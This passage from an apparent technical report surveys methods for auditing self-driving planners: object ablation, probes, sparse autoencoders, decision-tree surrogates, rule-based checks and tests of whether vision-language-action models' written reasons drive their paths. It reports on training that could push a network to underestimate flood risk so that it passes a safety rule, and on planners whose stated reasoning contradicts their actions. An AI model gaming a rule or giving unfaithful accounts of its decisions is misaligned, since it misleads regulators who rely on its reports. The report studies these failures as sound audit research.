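CADET's main score would not catch a planner that ignores water. If the planner lists a flood as an object with a relevance of 0.9, which is above the 0.6 cutoff, the score is zero whether the planner stops for the water or ignores it. Guo and colleagues built the score to detect reliance on irrelevant things, but the San Antonio failure may have come from ignoring a relevant one.

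An auditor could reuse the same two numbers to look for hazards the planner neglects, for example by computing ρ × (1 − I), which is not part of CADET. A flood with a relevance of 0.9 and an influence of 0.02 would score 0.88, while the average in-path vehicle in the table above would score 0.19. A high score would be a reason to investigate but would not prove a fault, because an object also has little influence when the car is already stopping for something else.

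A bigger obstacle is that standing water may not be on the list of objects that the planner's own detector produces. CADET removes entries from that list, and takes each object's position, speed and class from the same detector. If water has no entry, the auditor can't remove it or calculate its relevance. Waymo's car did register "potentially untraversable" water, so its system represents water somehow, but perhaps as a property of a stretch of road. An auditor could ablate that representation too if Waymo revealed where in the system it was.

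The lorry behind the car causes a different problem. CADET gives almost no relevance to objects behind the car, so it would treat a lorry following at the same speed as irrelevant. Yet the lorry matters even to the sound planner in the section 4 example, which stops for 5 cm of water on an empty road but drives through it if a lorry is one second behind. CADET would probably flag this reliance on the lorry as a bad habit, just as it would for Planner B at 15 cm. It would therefore not distinguish reasonable caution about a rear-end collision from B's exaggerated version, and suppressing the lorry's influence would remove both.

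One measure in CADET, the Causal Response Index, covers neglect. The tester changes a relevant object, for instance by making the car ahead brake, and the index is the share of cases in which the plan moves in the right direction. A planner that ignored relevant objects would therefore score badly. But even a small movement in the right direction counts, so the San Antonio car would have passed because it slowed before it drove into the water. A test for floods would have to require the planner to stop.

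Guo and colleagues report the index only for their synthetic planners, which scored between 0.63 and 0.69 before any repair. They give no figure for SparseDrive, so their audit shows that SparseDrive relies on some irrelevant objects but not how often it neglects relevant ones.

### Reading quantities with a probe

A network may have no list of objects to delete from. An auditor can then look for a quantity in its internal signals using a probe, a simple model that learns to read that quantity. Researchers build one as follows:

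1. They freeze the network, run it on many recorded scenes and save the signals from one layer.
2. They label each scene with the quantity they are looking for, such as the speed of the car ahead.
3. They train the probe, usually a weighted sum of the signals, to predict the label.
4. They test it on scenes that were not in its training data.
5. They train a second probe on the network's raw inputs, to see how much the network has added.

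The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might itself compute the answer from the signals, even if the network had done little of that computation.

Jeon and colleagues probed a planner trained by imitation, another trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, a network that predicts how traffic will move. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres across, and used probes to predict which square a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. For the imitation planner, the probe's F1 was above 0.5 for the car's own future position but below 0.1 for other vehicles, where a probe on the raw inputs scored even lower. Beyond about 10,000 training scenes, more data did little to improve predictions for other vehicles.

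The team then looked at the planners' internal signals before simulated collisions. In the imitation planner, the signal for nearby vehicles was weak and diffuse until about one second before impact, when it became concentrated close to the car. A car travelling at 40 mph cannot stop in that time. The reinforcement-learning planner showed a similar pattern, though it crashed too rarely to give much data.

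An auditor could use this method on a flood by plotting the depth a probe reads against the distance to the water. That would help identify the late-detection fault described in section 3. But the probe needs training scenes with known depths, which even the Brisbane flood recordings lack.

### Present but not used

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. Depth might be readable from Planner A's signals only because the camera images contain clues to depth and the network passes them along. A well-trained probe could then use those signals to estimate a risk of 0.02 while A acts on an estimate of 0.0005. An auditor who relied on the probe might wrongly conclude that A judges water well.

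Researchers test whether a network uses a signal by changing the signal and watching the output. Jeon and colleagues shifted the internal signal for one nearby vehicle in the direction that their probe associated with a different future position. In most cases, the new position was on the car's own path, to test whether the plan would avoid the vehicle. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction. The plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation planner, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning planner and 40 of 64 for SMART. The corrections worked in 20 of 34 cases.

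This is fair evidence that the networks use their predictions at least some of the time. The failures are harder to interpret, because the network may not have used the signal, or the plan may have changed too little to reach a different 12.5-metre square. The imitation planner did worst when it should have sped up, succeeding in only 4 of 15 cases, often because its plan stayed in the same square. The team also read the plan with another probe rather than letting the altered network drive, so the reading could have changed without any change in steering or speed.

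In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) measured the effect on a network's output. They studied three networks, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR, which forecast how road users will move but do not plan a car's path. Their probes sorted speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user into broad classes. For RedMotion, the probe classified speed correctly 94.5% of the time on Waymo's public data and 75.3% on another dataset, Argoverse 2.

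They then collected internal signals from fast and slow road users, found the main direction in which the two groups' signals differed, and added varying amounts of it to the signals. RedMotion's forecast speeds changed almost in proportion to the amount added. The correlation was 0.988 on Waymo's data, but only 0.877 on Argoverse 2, where the probe was also less accurate. They also altered the Waymo recordings so that all road users moved at about half speed. Pushing the signal towards "slow" then cut the average forecast error from 3.27 to 1.17 metres without retraining.

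RedMotion therefore uses its speed signal, but speed is an easy case because the network receives past speeds as input, whereas planners don't receive the depth of a flood. It is also uncertain what the speed direction represents. The directions for higher speed and acceleration were only 11.5 degrees apart, and the direction for "vehicle rather than pedestrian" was 10.9 degrees from the one for speed, so pushing along any of them changes all three to some extent. Signals for "deep water", "heavy rain" and "poor visibility" could easily overlap in the same way, and an auditor who changed one might attribute the effect of another to it.

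### Splitting signals with sparse autoencoders

An auditor using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the planner's internal signals into separate features without labels. People then try to work out what each feature means. Splitting the signals is useful because a single number inside a planner often responds to several unrelated things.

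The autoencoder takes a list of internal signals, x, and converts it into a list of feature strengths, z. It keeps only the strongest few and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original signals from those few, and training reduces the error

‖x − Dz‖²,

where the columns of D are the patterns that the features stand for. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise. Researchers name a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest. They can then change its strength, rebuild the signals and run the rest of the planner to see what happens.

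Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to GTRS and iPad. For GTRS they chose an autoencoder with 256 features, up to 64 of which could be active at once. In one scene, a feature for the yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, but it counted against the planner's chosen path, which went straight on. They stress that a highly active feature may contribute nothing to the final choice, so an auditor needs to measure both how active a feature is and how much it affects the output.

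The autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the planner's signals, but inserting it lowered GTRS's overall driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. The remaining 0.5% evidently affected driving, so the features an auditor studies describe a planner that behaves slightly differently from the original.

The team then switched off three features, and the score rose to 0.593. The planner stayed on the drivable area more often (0.875, up from 0.746) and caused fewer collisions, but it made less progress along the route (0.538, down from 0.638). One would want this sort of change in Planner B. However, Motzkus and Bernhard chose one feature because it lowered several of the planner's scores and the other two because they were closely related to it. They did not establish what any of the three represented. The improvement could therefore be like the wrong repair to Planner A in section 1, which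 only appeared to work.

Motzkus and Bernhard's work on GTRS is also relevant to floods. The planner rates each possible path on several criteria, such as whether it obeys traffic lights and stays on drivable ground. They found that a high rating means only that the network has detected no evidence of a violation. The traffic-light rating, for example, is at its maximum when there is no traffic light. A path through unrecognised water could get a high rating for the same reason, and an auditor could not tell from the rating whether the network had assessed the road surface or had detected nothing there.

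### Adding a hazard to the picture

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) use a method better suited than CADET to studying neglect. Their planner uses one front camera and keeps no list of objects, so they could not delete an object. Instead, they edited the camera image, for example by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and left the car's past motion and route instruction unchanged. They then compared the planner's features and chosen path before and after the edit. In one scene, turning the light red changed the path from driving on to a full stop.

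A regulator could do the same with water. If neither the features nor the path changed, the planner probably did not detect the flood. If the features changed but the path did not, the planner detected something but gave it too little weight, which would fit both A and B. Deleting the lorry could then help to distinguish A from B. *ExceptionDrive*, the study in section 4 of collapsed roads and other inserted hazards, measured only the path, so its results could not show whether planners had missed a hazard or given it too little weight.

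Edited images need careful checking. In one of Gagvani and colleagues' failed edits, the software put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. In another, the stop sign was clear but barely shortened the planned path, and either the planner or the picture might be at fault.

A feature's response to an edit was also a poor guide to its effect on driving. The team took features that responded to red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, strengthened each one directly, and measured how much more the planner braked. The correlation between response and braking was 0.172, so response explains only about 3% of the variation in braking. The two went in the same direction 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A few features controlled braking reliably, but an auditor could not find them just by looking for features that respond to a hazard.

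The camera image, including its combined effects with other inputs, accounted for about a third of the variation in this planner's features. The route instruction and the car's own recent motion accounted for the rest. Many of the features an auditor finds will therefore have little to do with hazards, though this doesn't make the planner unsafe.

A rare hazard may have no feature of its own, or it may have one that researchers discard. When Gagvani and colleagues grouped their 384 features by which ones were active together, they left out 125 that were active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, because correlations for such rare features are unreliable. If the planner had a feature for floodwater, it would probably have been among those 125. An auditor concerned with novel hazards would want to look at the rare features first.

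Developers can also make a network easier to interpret during training. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, added a training penalty that makes different internal signals respond to different parts of the image. A regulator could encourage this method in future designs, but it cannot be used to inspect a planner already on the road.

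### Which networks the researchers studied

None of these experiments tested a deployed commercial system. Guo and colleagues work for research bodies that include an institute of the carmaker Geely, and Motzkus works for the company Aumovio, but both teams tested research planners.

| Study | Networks | Main inputs | Where the team measured the effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Synthetic planners, SparseDrive | Simulated objects; six cameras | Planned path |
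| Jeon and colleagues | Imitation planner, reinforcement-learning planner, SMART | Positions, movements and maps | Plan as read by a probe |
| Taş and Wagner | Wayformer, RedMotion, HPTR | Past movements, maps and traffic lights | Forecast movements |
| Motzkus and Bernhard | GTRS, iPad | Cameras, own motion and route | Chosen path, scored on a benchmark of recorded drives |
| Gagvani and colleagues | Their own single-camera planner | Front camera, own motion and route | Chosen path in recorded scenes |

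Changing an internal signal shifted a plan or a forecast in all five studies, but no team showed what an altered network would do over a whole drive in which other road users reacted to it. The results might therefore exaggerate the seriousness of an error that the planner would correct half a second later, or miss small errors that would build up.

In Waymo's system, an auditor could ablate the objects in the sensor fusion encoder's output one by one, but would need probes or a sparse autoencoder to study the embeddings. The auditor would have to run these experiments on the student models in the cars, because a feature found in a teacher model may be missing or different in its student.

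## Rule extraction and planners built from readable parts

An auditor who can run a planner but cannot interpret its signals can fit a readable surrogate to it, usually a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. One branch might end in "stop" if there is water ahead, the water is deeper than 20 cm, and nothing is close behind. A regulator could read that branch and object to the 20 cm threshold. But the planner still drives the car, so the rules are useful only if they match how the planner behaves.

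### Fitting a tree to a planner

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the planner in a simulator and record each situation along with the planner's choice.
2. Describe each situation in quantities that people understand, such as speed, water depth and the gap to the vehicle behind.
3. Fit the tree. A program looks for the question that best separates one choice from another, then repeats the search within each branch.
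4. Measure fidelity, the share of fresh situations in which the tree makes the same choice as the planner.
5. Let the tree drive, check what the planner would have done in each situation the tree gets into, add the cases where they disagree, and fit the tree again.

The last step is necessary because small errors take a tree into situations that the planner would have avoided. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree imitated a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree followed the network closely on recorded states, but it switched rapidly between pushing left and right when it controlled the cart.

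Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that later studies still use for comparison. VIPER follows similar steps but gives more weight to situations in which the choice matters. The weight of a situation s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the network expects after taking action a, the minimum is over all available actions, and V(s) is the total it expects from its own choice. If every action leads to much the same outcome, the weight is close to zero. This made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play the video game Pong perfectly, compared with 7,967 for a method that counted every situation equally.

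Bastani and colleagues also proved that comparing two imitations only by how often they agree with the original can favour the worse one. In their example, one imitation makes the ideal choice everywhere except at a single junction but earns no reward, while the other rarely makes the ideal choice but earns nearly the maximum.

VIPER's weights are a problem for an auditor because they come from the network under examination. At the flood in section 1, sound estimates put the cost of going on at 20 and the cost of stopping at 1, so the weight should be 19. Planner A's estimates are 0.5 and 1, which give a weight of 0.5. VIPER would therefore sample this flood 38 times less often than it should, because A's estimates wrongly make the choice look unimportant. An auditor would do better to set the weights independently of the network.

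Trees are attractive mainly because a computer can prove how they will behave. Bastani and colleagues fitted a 31-node tree to a network that plays a simplified Pong, then used a program that checks logical formulas to search for any starting position from which the tree loses. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. They added a rule for that case and proved that the corrected tree never loses.

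The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. Their proof would be valuable to a developer who deployed the tree instead of the network, but it doesn't cover the network itself.

### Fidelity in recent studies

Fidelity figures for road driving are scarce. The closest recent ones are in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a planner on six written rules: avoid collisions, stay in lane, obey the speed limit, respect the car's physical limits, drive smoothly and make progress. For each planned path, they calculated how strongly each rule would push the path to change, then trained a small network to estimate the results quickly. The network's explanation named the same dominant rule as the full calculation in 71% to 72% of frames.

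Even the full calculation shows how a rule would alter the path but not whether the rule produced it. Ye and colleagues leave experiments that intervene on the planner to future work. None of the six rules concerns the road surface, so a path through a flooded lane could leave all six pressures near zero.

Outside driving, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to a network that reconfigures a power grid. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states. Agreement rose to 99.9% when they counted a match anywhere in the top three choices, but that measure would be useless for a planner that can only stop, slow or go on, because the top three would always include all its options.

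Fidelity is also separate from performance. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports that one surrogate for a game-playing network had 82.9% fidelity and played badly, while another had 54.7% and played better than the original. A developer looking for a replacement might prefer the second surrogate, but an auditor would not, because an auditor cannot find the planner's mistakes by studying a surrogate that avoids them.

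Greater fidelity usually requires a larger tree. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees up to 15 questions deep contained about 1,800 questions each. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always list the rules behind a single choice in a deep tree but cannot work through the whole tree themselves. An auditor could still use a computer to search for every branch that ends in "go on" with more than 15 cm of water ahead.

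*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the tree by letting each question combine several quantities and by merging similar branches. It reduced one controller, which rocks a car out of a valley, to two rules. The method also groups similar situations before fitting, so that common ones do not dominate, and then adds small random variations. Grouping would help keep thousands of hours of dry roads from outweighing a few floods. The variations would not help if the recordings contained no floods, because a slightly altered dry road is still dry. None of the nine test tasks was road driving.

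A good decision tree could reveal how a planner weighs risks. Suppose an auditor fits one to each planner's choices in the flood tests of section 4, using water depth and the gap to the vehicle behind. Planner A's tree would show it stopping at depths between 19 and 26 cm, depending on the traffic. Planner B's would show it stopping for 3 cm on an empty road but driving through 26 cm with a lorry one second behind, and a regulator could see that planner B gives traffic far too much weight. This works only if the tree can use depth as an input. A tree that receives only the planner's list of objects cannot account for water missing from that list.

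### Twenty floods in 100,000 decisions

In an invented example, a decision tree agrees with a planner in 99% of 100,000 recorded decisions, only 20 of which involve deep water. The 1,000 disagreements could include all 20 deep-water decisions, and correcting those 20 would raise the tree's fidelity only from 99% to 99.02%. Even a tree with 99.98% fidelity could disagree with the planner on every deep-water decision.

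This is fairly likely because of how programs fit trees. A question that sorts out 20 cases improves the score very little when other questions sort out thousands, and many programs don't allow branches with too few cases. If the minimum were 50, the 20 floods could not get their own branch. They would be grouped with whatever they most resembled, perhaps stationary obstacles, under a rule such as "stop for anything stationary in the path". A regulator who read that rule would conclude that the planner stops for deep water, even if it had driven into all 20 floods.

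If the regulator compared the tree with the planner on 1,000 of the recorded decisions, chosen at random, it would probably miss the problem, because there is an 82% chance that none of them would involve deep water.

The regulator therefore needs a separate fidelity figure for deep water, measured on cases not used to fit the tree. Twenty cases would be too few, because even if the tree agreed with the planner on all of them, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 cases with no disagreements.

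These cases are easier to obtain than the ones needed to check a planner's probability estimates, because the auditor needs to know only what the planner chose, not whether the water was really impassable. The auditor can generate as many floods as the simulator allows, though the results depend on how accurately it models water.

Many of the test cases should have water close to the depth at which the planner switches from driving on to stopping. Almost any tree will agree with the planner about a puddle or a submerged car, so easy cases would inflate the measured agreement. Some cases should also come from runs in which the tree drives, for the reason the pole-balancing experiment showed.

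The regulator should also see separate results for darkness, heavy rain and close traffic, because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), a learned driver reliably obeyed a speed rule from the UK Highway Code in common conditions but complied only 43.6% of the time in one scenario covered by the same rule. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging the regions where a surrogate is unreliable.

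If a single tree does badly on floods, the auditor can fit another to floods alone. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) describes a similar remedy. A model fitted to all conditions misjudged the probability of a rare failure by 49.5%, and adding a second model fitted near the failures cut the error to 0.9%.

Even if the tree closely matched the planner's decisions in flood scenes, that would not prove that the two rely on the same cues. The planner may have learned to stop for barriers rather than water, as section 5 described, so the auditor has to include scenes with floods but no barriers, and scenes with barriers but no floods.

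### Planners whose rules drive the car

Developers can avoid the question of fidelity by using the readable rules to control the car. One option is a planner that produces a cost map, which assigns a cost to each place the car could be over the next few seconds, and then takes the lowest-cost path. Ye and colleagues cite a 2019 planner by Zeng and colleagues as an example. An auditor could see from the map whether the flooded lane had a high cost. The map would not show why a network had given the lane a low cost, which could come from a low probability of deep water or from a low value placed on the car.

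Engineers can also rank rules, so that a lower rule applies only where the higher ones leave a choice. Waymo's remedy for school buses ranked waiting for the bus above moving out of the way. An auditor who could see the ranking could have questioned the original order before any car passed a bus.

Researchers have also trained decision trees to drive directly instead of imitating a neural network. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Paleja, Niu and colleagues trained small trees that end in simple formulas for steering and speed. In simulated driving, the trees matched other methods or outperformed them by up to 33%, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the neural networks. In *ADRD* (2025), language models write the tree as program code, which engineers can edit.

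Another approach keeps the learned planner but puts a rule-based check between it and the car. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a check known as a shield. For each possible action, the shield calculates the probability of breaking a written safety rule within a set number of steps, assuming the car takes the safest actions afterwards. It blocks any action whose risk is above a chosen threshold. If every action is above the threshold, it allows only the least risky one.

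Rieder and colleagues explain the shield's decisions with small trees. One tree classifies the situation by how many actions are too risky, another shows which actions the shield allows, and a third shows how a blocked action could lead to harm. At a flooded road with a lorry close behind, an auditor could compare the risk of stopping with the risk of driving on. But the shield needs a model of the world in advance, and someone has to include water in that model.

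### How Mosaic chooses between two planners

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, combine a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, with FlowDrive, a learned planner that already has some rule-based post-processing. At each step, Mosaic chooses between them as follows:

1. Each planner proposes a path.
2. A shared check predicts where other road users will be if they keep their present speed and direction. It rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds for which the car would be at fault.
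3. A formula scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the one with the highest score.
4. If the check rejects both paths, the car brakes hard in a straight line, at 8 m/s².

The score is

collision × drivable area × direction × progress gate × performance.

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and a path that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall. The progress gate lowers the score of paths that barely move. Performance is a weighted average of time to a possible collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2). When the two paths tied, as they did in 52.6% of steps, Mosaic took the learned planner's path by default.

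The team tested Mosaic on 1,118 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark built from real drives. The table shows the results when other vehicles react to the car.

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own check | 25 | 35 | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive with its own check | 25 | 32 | 92.96 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 | 28 | 92.37 |
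| FlowDrive with the shared check | 15 | 23 | 93.37 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 | 92.82 |
| Both planners with the shared check (Mosaic) | 16 | 17 | 94.18 |

Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 25 for each planner on its own. The reduction came from the check rather than from combining the planners, since either planner did about as well with the same check. The planners' own checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked half as hard. Le Large and colleagues say that no planner could have avoided ten of the 16 collisions, because of flaws in the benchmark, and that blame was wrongly assigned in two others.

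Combining the planners did improve the driving in other ways. On interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios, Mosaic scored 54.10, while the better of its two planners scored 44.05. The clearest gain was in avoiding crashed cars, where each planner scored zero and Mosaic scored 29.80. There were only ten scenarios of that type, so this could amount to about three successes. In construction zones, Mosaic scored 17.85, no better than either planner. Mosaic chooses between the two planners' paths, so it has no good option when both are bad. Construction zones are one of the hazards over which Waymo has had to issue a recall.

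Mosaic would be much easier to audit than a single network, because a log can show which planner proposed the path, whether the check rejected the alternative and how each path scored. The log won't explain why FlowDrive proposed a particular path, but the auditor may not need to know that if the check is good enough.

An auditor can also use the formula to find a gap before an accident happens. None of Mosaic's checks covers water. If the map marks a flooded lane as drivable and no vehicle is near, a path straight through the water can score 1 on every factor. A path that brakes steadily to a stop covers about half the distance, so its performance score is (5 × 0.5 + 7 + 2)/14, or about 0.82. Mosaic would therefore choose the path through the water even if one of its planners had proposed stopping.

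The benchmark would not have exposed this, because halving or doubling the weights for progress and time to collision changed the overall score by at most 0.33 points. Le Large and colleagues reasonably take this small effect as a sign that they did not tune the weights to the test. But it also makes a high score weak evidence that the weights are right for a rare hazard.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

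Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that surrogates are the wrong solution. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere could replace it, so a surrogate used to explain a black box must be wrong in some cases, and the people relying on it may not know which ones. The 20 floods illustrate this problem, and the losing position in VIPER's tree is a real instance of it.

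Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a defendant's age and number of past offences, the difference in accuracy is often small or absent. One example is a short list of rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when a readable model performs equally well.

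Test results for driving planners support Rudin's argument more than one might expect, given the objection that driving is harder than predicting rearrest. In the comparison by Le Large and colleagues, PDM-Closed outscored FlowDrive without its rule-based additions, by 92.12 to 85.37 on nuPlan with reacting traffic and by 41.23 to 36.96 on the unusual scenarios of interPlan. The advantage does not hold against every learned planner, since GIGAFLOW, which learned to drive entirely in simulation, scored 93.8 on nuPlan. Hu and colleagues also note that engineers cannot prepare rules for every situation, and that learned planners have shown promise in unusual ones.

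These results have a limitation that matters a great deal for floods. nuPlan gives each planner a list of objects and a map, which are meaningful quantities that suit readable models, but a real car starts with camera images and laser returns. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) points out that rule-based planners depend on deep networks to interpret the sensor data, and that the quality of this perception limits them.

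Rudin's argument is therefore much stronger for weighing a hazard than for detecting it. Nobody has shown that a car needs an unreadable network to compare the consequences of stopping with those of losing the car. But there may be no readable model that recognises deep water in a camera image as well as an unreadable network does.

### What a rule about untraversable water achieves

Suppose a regulator requires every car to obey the rule "never enter untraversable water". To apply the rule, a computer needs a definition of "untraversable", such as an estimated probability of at least 0.001 that the water is impassable, and a learned network supplies that estimate.

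The table applies this rule to the invented planners in section 4 and shows the depth at which each one switches from driving on to stopping.

| Vehicle behind | Sound planner | Planner A, with or without the rule | Planner B without the rule | Planner B with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 cm | 19 cm | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| 4 seconds | 5 cm | 21 cm | 18 cm | 10 cm |
| 2 seconds | 7 cm | 23 cm | 23 cm | 10 cm |
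| 1 second | 10 cm | 26 cm | 27 cm | 10 cm |

The rule largely repairs B, which now stops when the water is 10 cm deep, however close the lorry is. It does not help A, because A's estimates are forty times too low. They do not reach 0.001 until the water is 26 cm deep, and A would have stopped by then without the rule.

Waymo reported that its car in San Antonio had detected "potentially untraversable" water before driving in. A strict rule against entering any water with that label should have stopped the car, provided that the label appeared early enough to brake. A rule that applied only to water that was certainly untraversable might not have stopped it.

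A lower threshold would catch more of A's mistakes, but it would also make a car with accurate estimates stop for shallower water. Stopped cars can block flooded streets, as robotaxis have done in San Francisco. A regulator can at least see the threshold and argue about it, which is not possible when the trade-off exists only inside a network.

The rule also makes the rest of the audit easier to define, because the regulator no longer has to infer how the planner balances a flood against a lorry. Testers still have to find out how often the estimate falls below 0.001 when the water is impassable, which they can measure with real floods of known depth. The evidence so far is not encouraging, since the detector that Malone and colleagues trained at one flood in Brisbane marked the water much less accurately at the other four.

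Training could also undermine the rule. If developers train the whole system together and reward it for making progress, the network can increase its reward by lowering its water estimates, because lower estimates mean fewer stops. The rule removed the bias against stopping from the weighing, but training would then reintroduce it in the estimate. The planner would still follow the rule, but B would have turned into A. Developers can reduce this risk by training the water estimate only on measured depths, not on the driving reward, and an auditor should ask whether they did.

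## Planners that explain themselves in words

Some planners output a written reason for each manoeuvre, such as "shallow water, proceed slowly". A regulator can read this reason without special tools, and it comes from the system that drives the car rather than from a surrogate model fitted afterwards. Its value to an audit depends on its faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reason actually produced the decision. Researchers have tested faithfulness by changing the sentence or the scene and checking whether the path also changes.

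These planners are vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and sometimes a route instruction, writes a short piece of reasoning, and then produces a path. Because the text comes first, it could influence the path, unlike the explanations that NHTSA asked Waymo to write after the school bus incidents.

### How Alpamayo learns to give reasons

NVIDIA publishes the trained networks of its Alpamayo models, so outsiders can experiment on them. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first version. A vision-language model reads the images and writes the reasoning, and a second network, the action expert, turns the first model's internal signals into a path covering about six seconds. Those signals come from the images and the car's motion as well as the text, so the path does not have to follow the written reasoning.

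The planner learned to write reasons from about 700,000 labelled video segments. A person or a language model such as GPT-5 labelled each one in three steps:

1. Look at the two seconds before a decision and pick out what might have caused it.
2. Watch the next six seconds to see what the driver did.
3. Write a sentence that links the decision to its causes.

Each label is a labeller's explanation of why someone else braked or steered. The labeller chooses the driving decision from a fixed list but may name any cause. NVIDIA's examples of causes include speed bumps, construction and weather, but not standing water.

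Human labellers also discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving. If they discarded clips of drivers who drove into deep water, the remaining flood clips would show drivers who stopped, turned round or got through. From those who got through, a planner could easily learn to write "shallow water" when a car slows down and carries on.

After this imitation stage, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward. A large reasoning model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference label. A consistency reward was 1 if the path matched the manoeuvre in the text and 0 otherwise. The third reward scored the path itself, including how close it was to the human driver's path and whether it led to a collision.

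NVIDIA has since released both larger and smaller versions. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, was trained on about 3.7 million reasoning examples. *LLM Info*, NVIDIA's fact sheet on the product line, says that written reasons make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable". But NVIDIA intends this model to train and grade smaller models, not to drive a car, and the smaller models' reasons may differ from its own.

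The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is small enough to run on board. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it writes reasoning only when needed, which saves computing time in routine driving. An auditor may therefore find no explanation where one would be most useful, for example if the planner mistook a flood for a wet road and treated driving toward it as routine.

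### What a consistency score measures

To score consistency, NVIDIA's software converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". It then extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text and checks whether the actions match it in speed and steering. The table shows how a small version of Alpamayo-R1 scored after different kinds of training.

| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
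|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When training rewarded only the quality of the explanations, the text improved but matched the planner's path less closely. A regulator who judged the planner by its text would therefore have preferred the version whose explanations were a poorer guide to what the car would do.

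The consistency reward fixed much of this, but agreement between the text and the path doesn't prove that the text is faithful. Both depend on the same images, so they can match even if the text has no effect on the path. The score also doesn't check whether the stated reason is correct, so a car that wrote "shallow water, proceed slowly", slowed down and drove into a creek would score 1.

### Changing the words

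In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) reported the first large study of whether a planner's stated reasoning affects its plan. They trained versions of the same vision-language model on about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, leaving out different information each time. GPT-4.1 wrote the example reasoning in the training data after seeing the path the human driver took.

In closed-loop tests, the full planner scored 92.38 out of 100. A version that wrote no reasoning scored 92.60, and one with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.54. Removing the text describing the car's motion and route lowered the score to 79.19. The team concluded that the planners mostly extrapolated from recent motion, and that the reasoning was a by-product.

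They also mirrored the car's recorded sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, one planner still wrote a correct argument for the original manoeuvre but drove the opposite way.

These results are striking, but a blind planner scores 92.54 on the same test, so the test requires little reasoning. A car's recent motion is a good guide on an ordinary road, but it can't show whether there is a flood around the next bend. The scores are therefore weak evidence about what reasoning would contribute when a car reaches floodwater.

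Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured changes in the planner's path, which can occur even when its driving score stays the same. They tested four trained VLAs, keeping the images fixed while they deleted each planner's own text, replaced it with meaningless filler, inserted a decision from another scene, or rewrote or negated the decision. Because planners can react to any new wording, the team subtracted the change that a harmless paraphrase caused. The table gives the remaining change in the path as a percentage of the change from blanking the cameras.

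| Planner | Deleted | Filler | Another scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

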